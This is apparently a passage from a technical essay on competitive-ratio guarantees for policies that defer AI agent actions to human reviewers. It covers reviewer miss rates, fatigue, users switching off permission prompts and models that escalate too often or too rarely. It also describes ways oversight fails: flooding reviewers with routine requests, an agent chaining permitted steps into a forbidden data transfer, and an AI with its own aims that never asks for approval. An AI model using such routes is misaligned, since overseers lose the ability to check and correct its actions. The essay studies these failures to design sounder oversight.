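Liu and colleagues present Yao's principle as a way to construct an oblivious adversary, one who draws the inputs from a hard distribution. An adaptive adversary can do the same and ignore everything it sees, so every lower bound from Yao's principle also holds against these stronger adversaries. For example, Baligács and colleagues use three small loops to prove that no randomized explorer can have a ratio below about 1.116, and this limit still holds if the adversary watches the explorer.

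If the adversary watches the policy, the best possible ratio may no longer match the lower bound. For hand-overs, the exponential distribution still gives a lower bound of 1.582, but the best possible ratio is 2. For separate cases in which an adaptive offline adversary chooses the stake last, the lower bound is still 9.25, but the best possible ratio is 10. A designer who found a policy with a ratio of 2 and compared it only with the 1.582 bound might spend a long time looking for an impossible improvement.

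Yao's principle is not enough here because its hard distribution cannot react to the policy's random choices. Against an adaptive offline adversary, whenever the derandomization theorem applies, any limit on deterministic policies also holds for randomized ones. Limits on deterministic policies are often easier to prove. For hand-overs, the proof needed only an adversary who makes the task last one step longer than the policy waits.

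### Decision-makers who cannot see each other

The derandomization theorem can fail when several parties make the decisions and none of them sees the whole position. *The Scheduler is Very Powerful in Competitive Analysis of Distributed List Accessing* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2018) gives a small example with three computers. From time to time, an adversary gives a new number to one of them and tells the other two that a new number exists, but not where it is. Those two must find it by reading the other computers' records, and performance is measured by the number of reads.

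A planner who knows where the number is needs two reads, one for each computer that lacks it. The adversary can force any deterministic method to make three reads, for a ratio of 1.5. In the randomized method, each searching computer flips one coin to decide whether to look now or wait two rounds, and another to decide where to look first. Waiting can help because the other searcher may have found the number and copied it by then. This method needs 2.875 reads on average, so its ratio is 23/16, or about 1.44, even against an adaptive offline adversary.

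The deterministic policy in the theorem's proof bases each decision on the full record of the game, which none of these computers can do. For separate cases, a coin flip beats the best deterministic policy for much the same reason. In both games, the adversary has already fixed something the decision-maker cannot see, and an unpredictable choice prevents the adversary from exploiting that ignorance.

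Spreading the work over many computers does not always create such an exception. *Online Locality Meets Distributed Quantum Computing* (2024) studies a model in which an algorithm must label each point of a network after seeing only its surroundings, though it remembers everything it has already seen. In this model, if a randomized algorithm succeeds against an adaptive adversary, then at least one fixed string of coin flips works for every network of a given size. A deterministic algorithm can search for that string in advance and use it every time.

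## Which assumptions fail with real reviewers and real costs?

A competitive ratio is guaranteed only when its assumptions hold, including those about the range of stakes, the cost of a review and the quality of the reviewer. An organisation can easily get any of these wrong. The ratios below are worked examples of what happens then, based on the earlier single case in which a review costs $10 and the hidden stake is between $1 and $1,000. The best policy in that case defers with probability 11/12 and has a ratio of 9.25. The evidence about people and language models comes from published studies, none of which proves a competitive ratio for human review.

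### Stakes outside the assumed range

If a case has a stake of $10,000, the policy still lets the AI act alone one time in twelve, so the expected cost is about $843. The optimum is still the $10 review, so the ratio is 84.25.

Always reviewing has a ratio of 10 however large the stake is, so it beats the coin when the worst stake exceeds $1,090. A designer who chooses the coin for its ratio of 9.25 is therefore assuming that the estimate of the worst stake is no more than 9 percent too low. Overestimating it does far less harm. A policy built for stakes of up to $10,000 defers 99 percent of the time, and its ratio is 9.92 whether the true limit is $1,000 or $10,000.

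The coin's ratio also depends on the actual cost of a review. It rises to 18.4 if a review costs $20 and to 17.6 if a review costs $5. In the $5 case, it rises because the AI still acts alone one time in twelve, while the planner's cost for a dangerous case has halved.

The geometric-mean threshold for a single review also requires the designer to know both limits on the stakes, as *Online Search With Best-Price and Query-Based Predictions* (2021) notes. If the designer's upper limit is ten times too high or too low, the ratio is about 3.2 times the best possible ratio.

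### A reviewer who misses errors

Suppose the reviewer overlooks 5 percent of the AI's errors, and each missed error costs the full stake. Reviewing a $1,000 case that the AI got wrong then costs $60 on average: $10 for the review and $50 for the harm from missed errors. The planner has the same reviewer, so the optimum for that case is also $60.

The coin's ratio hardly changes, from 9.25 to 9.30, but its expected cost on a $1,000 case rises from $92.50 to $138. If the designer recalculates the best policy for this reviewer, the ratio improves to 6.74, but the new policy reviews only 63 percent of cases, and a $1,000 case costs $404 on average.

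| Errors the reviewer misses | Average cost of reviewing a $1,000 case | Best ratio | Share of cases reviewed | Expected cost of a $1,000 case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | 9.25 | 92% | $92.50 |
| 5% | $60 | 6.74 | 63% | $404 |
| 24.2% | $252 | 3.25 | 24% | $818 |
| 55% | $560 | 1.73 | 8% | $967 |
| 86.4% | $874 | 1.14 | 1% | $998 |

The ratio looks best when the reviewer is nearly useless, because the planner can then do little better than the policy. A designer can avoid this by comparing the policy with a planner who has a perfect reviewer. With a 5 percent miss rate, the best policy under that comparison reviews 96 percent of cases and has a ratio of 9.69. With an 86.4 percent miss rate, it reviews every case and has a ratio of 87.4, which reflects much more fairly how poor the reviewer is.

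The last three miss rates in the table come from experiments with people. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent. Each person judged twelve actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional approval prompt, people approved 55 percent of the forbidden actions. When the prompt also showed the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5 percent. With a display that linked the action to the relevant earlier steps, they approved 24.2 percent, though the study was too small to establish that this display was better than the log.

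The better display also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, so the review cost depends partly on the designer's choice of display. Reviewers refused 14 percent of legitimate actions with the best display, compared with 8 percent with the conventional prompt. The worked examples leave out the cost of those refusals.

The 86.4 percent miss rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic used the results to justify making that check the default in its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. Even so, real developers could do much better than these testers and still be unreliable.

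Reviewers may miss errors without realising it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent's code sometimes passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. The participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that wants to know its reviewers' miss rate should therefore plant known errors rather than ask reviewers how confident they are.

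Policies that learn from reviews can also overestimate the agent's accuracy when reviewers miss errors. Take the earlier shop, where a wrong decision costs $20, a review costs $5 and the agent is right 60 percent of the time. A clerk who misses 55 percent of errors would pass 82 percent of the agent's decisions as correct. A learning policy would estimate the agent's accuracy to be above the 75 percent threshold and stop the reviews. Stopping is cheaper with this clerk, whose reviews prevent only $3.60 of harm per request. But the shop would think the agent was wrong 18 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, and would not discover that a better clerk was worth paying for.

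### A reviewer whose attention runs out

We can no longer add up the single-case guarantees over a stream if each review makes the next one less reliable.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated every action whose score reached a threshold. Turan assumed that the reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

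| Capacity *C* | Best escalation rate | Danger that passes at the best rate | Danger that passes if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse because the reviewer spends attention on harmless actions and then approves dangerous ones. The shares are high even at the best rate, partly because the risk scores were poor. The system would have had to escalate nearly all the safe actions to catch every dangerous one. Turan says that the study assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and that the advantage of escalating less follows directly from that assumption.

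The same fatigue curve can invalidate a competitive-ratio guarantee. Suppose 65 cases with $1 stakes arrive, followed by 25 with $1,000 stakes, and the capacity is 25. A policy that reviews everything tires the reviewer before the serious cases arrive and costs about $20,900 in total. The planner leaves the first 65 cases to the AI and gives the rest to a fresh reviewer, for a total of $315. The ratio is about 66, although always reviewing guarantees a ratio of 10 when the reviewer never tires. An attacker could do this deliberately by flooding the reviewer with routine requests.

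One response is to build fatigue into the policy. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) train a policy that counts the cases it has already sent to the human. Their simulated human improves during a short warm-up and then declines. For the same share of cases handled by the AI, the policy was more accurate on average than methods that assume constant human performance. However, it has no worst-case bound, and the fatigue curves are again assumptions.

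### What happens to real reviewers over time

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits fatigue, but fatigue was the smaller problem, because reviewers who stayed as fresh as they were at the start of a session would still miss about five out of six dangerous commands.

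In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied real work over a longer period, following 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. Approval rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents may have improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality to rule this out.

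Evidence from medicine is mixed. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes an analysis of 2.9 million examinations in which longer shifts and heavier workloads were associated with more major discrepancies in how radiologists read the images. But Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women, and found that cancer detection did not fall over the course of 200 cases read without a substantial break. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. Specificity therefore rose, whereas it declined among the 197 radiologists mentioned at the beginning.

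*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) tested for decision fatigue in nurses who assess callers to a Swedish medical advice line. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which they argue most earlier studies did not do. Tired nurses were no more likely to fall back on their usual urgency rating or to choose a higher one, and every main test favoured "no difference" by a factor of more than 22.

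The mammogram readers were specialists who chose their own pace and breaks. A developer who gets a permission prompt in the middle of other work has neither advantage, and Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of such prompts. It therefore seems reasonable to expect developers' attention to decline, but not to assume that it follows a fatigue curve measured in another job. Designers need to measure how often their organisation's own reviewers catch errors early and late in a session.

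### An AI that misjudges when to escalate

The theorems also assume that the system makes the comparison the policy requires. In practice, a language model may decide for itself whether to ask a human for a review. In the shop with $5 reviews and $20 errors, it should ask when its chance of being right is below 75 percent.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured the thresholds that eight language models use, drawing on records of human decisions in five domains: hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments, film preferences and, as a separate robustness check, ethical dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each model predicted what the human had decided and received a hint stating how accurate a simple rule was for cases of that kind, such as 91 percent. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model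 would escalate half the time.

These implicit thresholds ranged from 53 percent to over 100 percent. A threshold above 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model escalates more than half the time even when it is certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold, which was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. In the shop, a model with a threshold of 53 percent would handle requests that it gets right 60 percent of the time, at an average cost of $8, when escalating them would cost $5. A model with a threshold of 91 percent would escalate requests that it gets right 90 percent of the time, at a cost of $5, when handling them itself would cost $2 on average.

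When they had no hint, most models also overestimated their own accuracy, in 66 percent of the combinations of model and condition. This fault is separate from having the wrong threshold, and one did not predict the other.

Telling GPT-5-mini that errors cost four times as much as escalating, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65 to 87 percent. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs alone had almost no effect, but fine-tuning it to calculate the expected cost step by step made its decisions almost perfect, even in a domain left out of the training. Without a hint about its accuracy, the fine-tuned model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84 percent. These models are no longer among the strongest, so their particular thresholds matter less than the finding that a designer can't infer a threshold from a model's size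 or family. It is safer to let ordinary software compare the costs and make any random choices, though it still needs a sound estimate of the AI's accuracy.

### A policy that people switch off

Users can also change the policy. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those 105, users had let actions through automatically, which the paper attributes to too many prompts that explain too little.

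If a quarter of cases skip review whatever the policy decides, a policy designed to defer 92 percent of cases defers only 69 percent, and its ratio rises from 9.25 to 31.9. Even a policy that always defers would have a ratio of 25.75. A policy with a slightly worse theoretical ratio may therefore be a better choice if it interrupts users less and they leave it switched on.

### Decisions that change later cases

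A policy can look bad only because its decisions changed the inputs, as when a customer drops a dispute after a clerk joins it.

A bad policy can also achieve a perfect ratio when its decisions affect later requests. Suppose an agent proposes a change to the shop's refund rules. Allowing the change costs only $1 directly, but makes each of the next ten requests cost $1,000 if allowed without review. A policy that allows the change and reviews all ten requests at $10 each costs $101. That is the offline optimum for the resulting sequence, so the ratio is 1. Reviewing the change first would have cost $10 and left ten ordinary requests that cost $1 each to allow, for a total of $20.

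Hossain and colleagues describe a similar problem within a single task. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from. Assigning each step its own stake makes little sense in such a task. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with the full log and the same number with the best display.

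A more useful benchmark would be what would have happened if the policy had decided differently from the start, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues do with their mentor. That requires a model of how earlier decisions affect later cases, which competitive analysis was designed not to need.

### An AI with aims of its own

So far, the AI has at worst misjudged when to ask. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) consider an AI that decides whether to ask based on its own rewards. At each step, the AI either acts ("play") or submits its action for approval ("ask"), while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

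Their main theorem gives conditions under which an AI that gains from playing instead of asking does not harm the human. It assumes that each player's expected total reward splits into two parts:

- AI's value = Φ + (a part that depends only on the human's policy)
- human's value = Φ + (a part that depends only on the AI's policy)

Here Φ is the same function for both players. The second part of the AI's value stays the same when the AI switches from asking to playing, so if the AI gains from the switch, Φ must have risen. The theorem also assumes that the second part of the human's value does not fall when the AI asks less often. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption. The human's total value therefore cannot fall when the AI gains from the switch.

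Giving the two players identical rewards is the simplest way to meet both conditions, but it makes the conclusion almost immediate. For an AI with aims of its own, what matters is how much protection remains when the rewards differ. If the two players' values never differ by more than *δ*, the AI must gain more than 2*δ* by switching to playing before the human is sure to gain as well. If each player's reward at every step may differ from a shared reward by up to *κ*, a switch that benefits the AI can lower the human's value by up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the factor by which the players discount each further step.

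That second allowance is large. In the paper's gridworld test, *γ* is 0.99, and the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 50 for a safety violation. A private preference of only 0.1 per step, equal to the penalty for asking, would allow the human to lose up to 40.

In the gridworld, an agent whose original route ran through lava learned to ask near danger, and the players reached the goal without violations while intervening on about 28 percent of steps. In a second test, based on tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock, the AI learned to ask at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones. Both players received the same rewards in these tests, and a language model played the human in the second, so the results provide little evidence about an AI that wants to avoid oversight.

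Overman and Bayati rule out overrides to isolate what would make an AI choose to ask. A competitive guarantee, by contrast, needs software that applies the policy, can block an action, and cannot be altered by the AI. Otherwise, an AI that prefers never to ask will never defer, whatever the policy, which gives a ratio of 100 in the $1,000 example.
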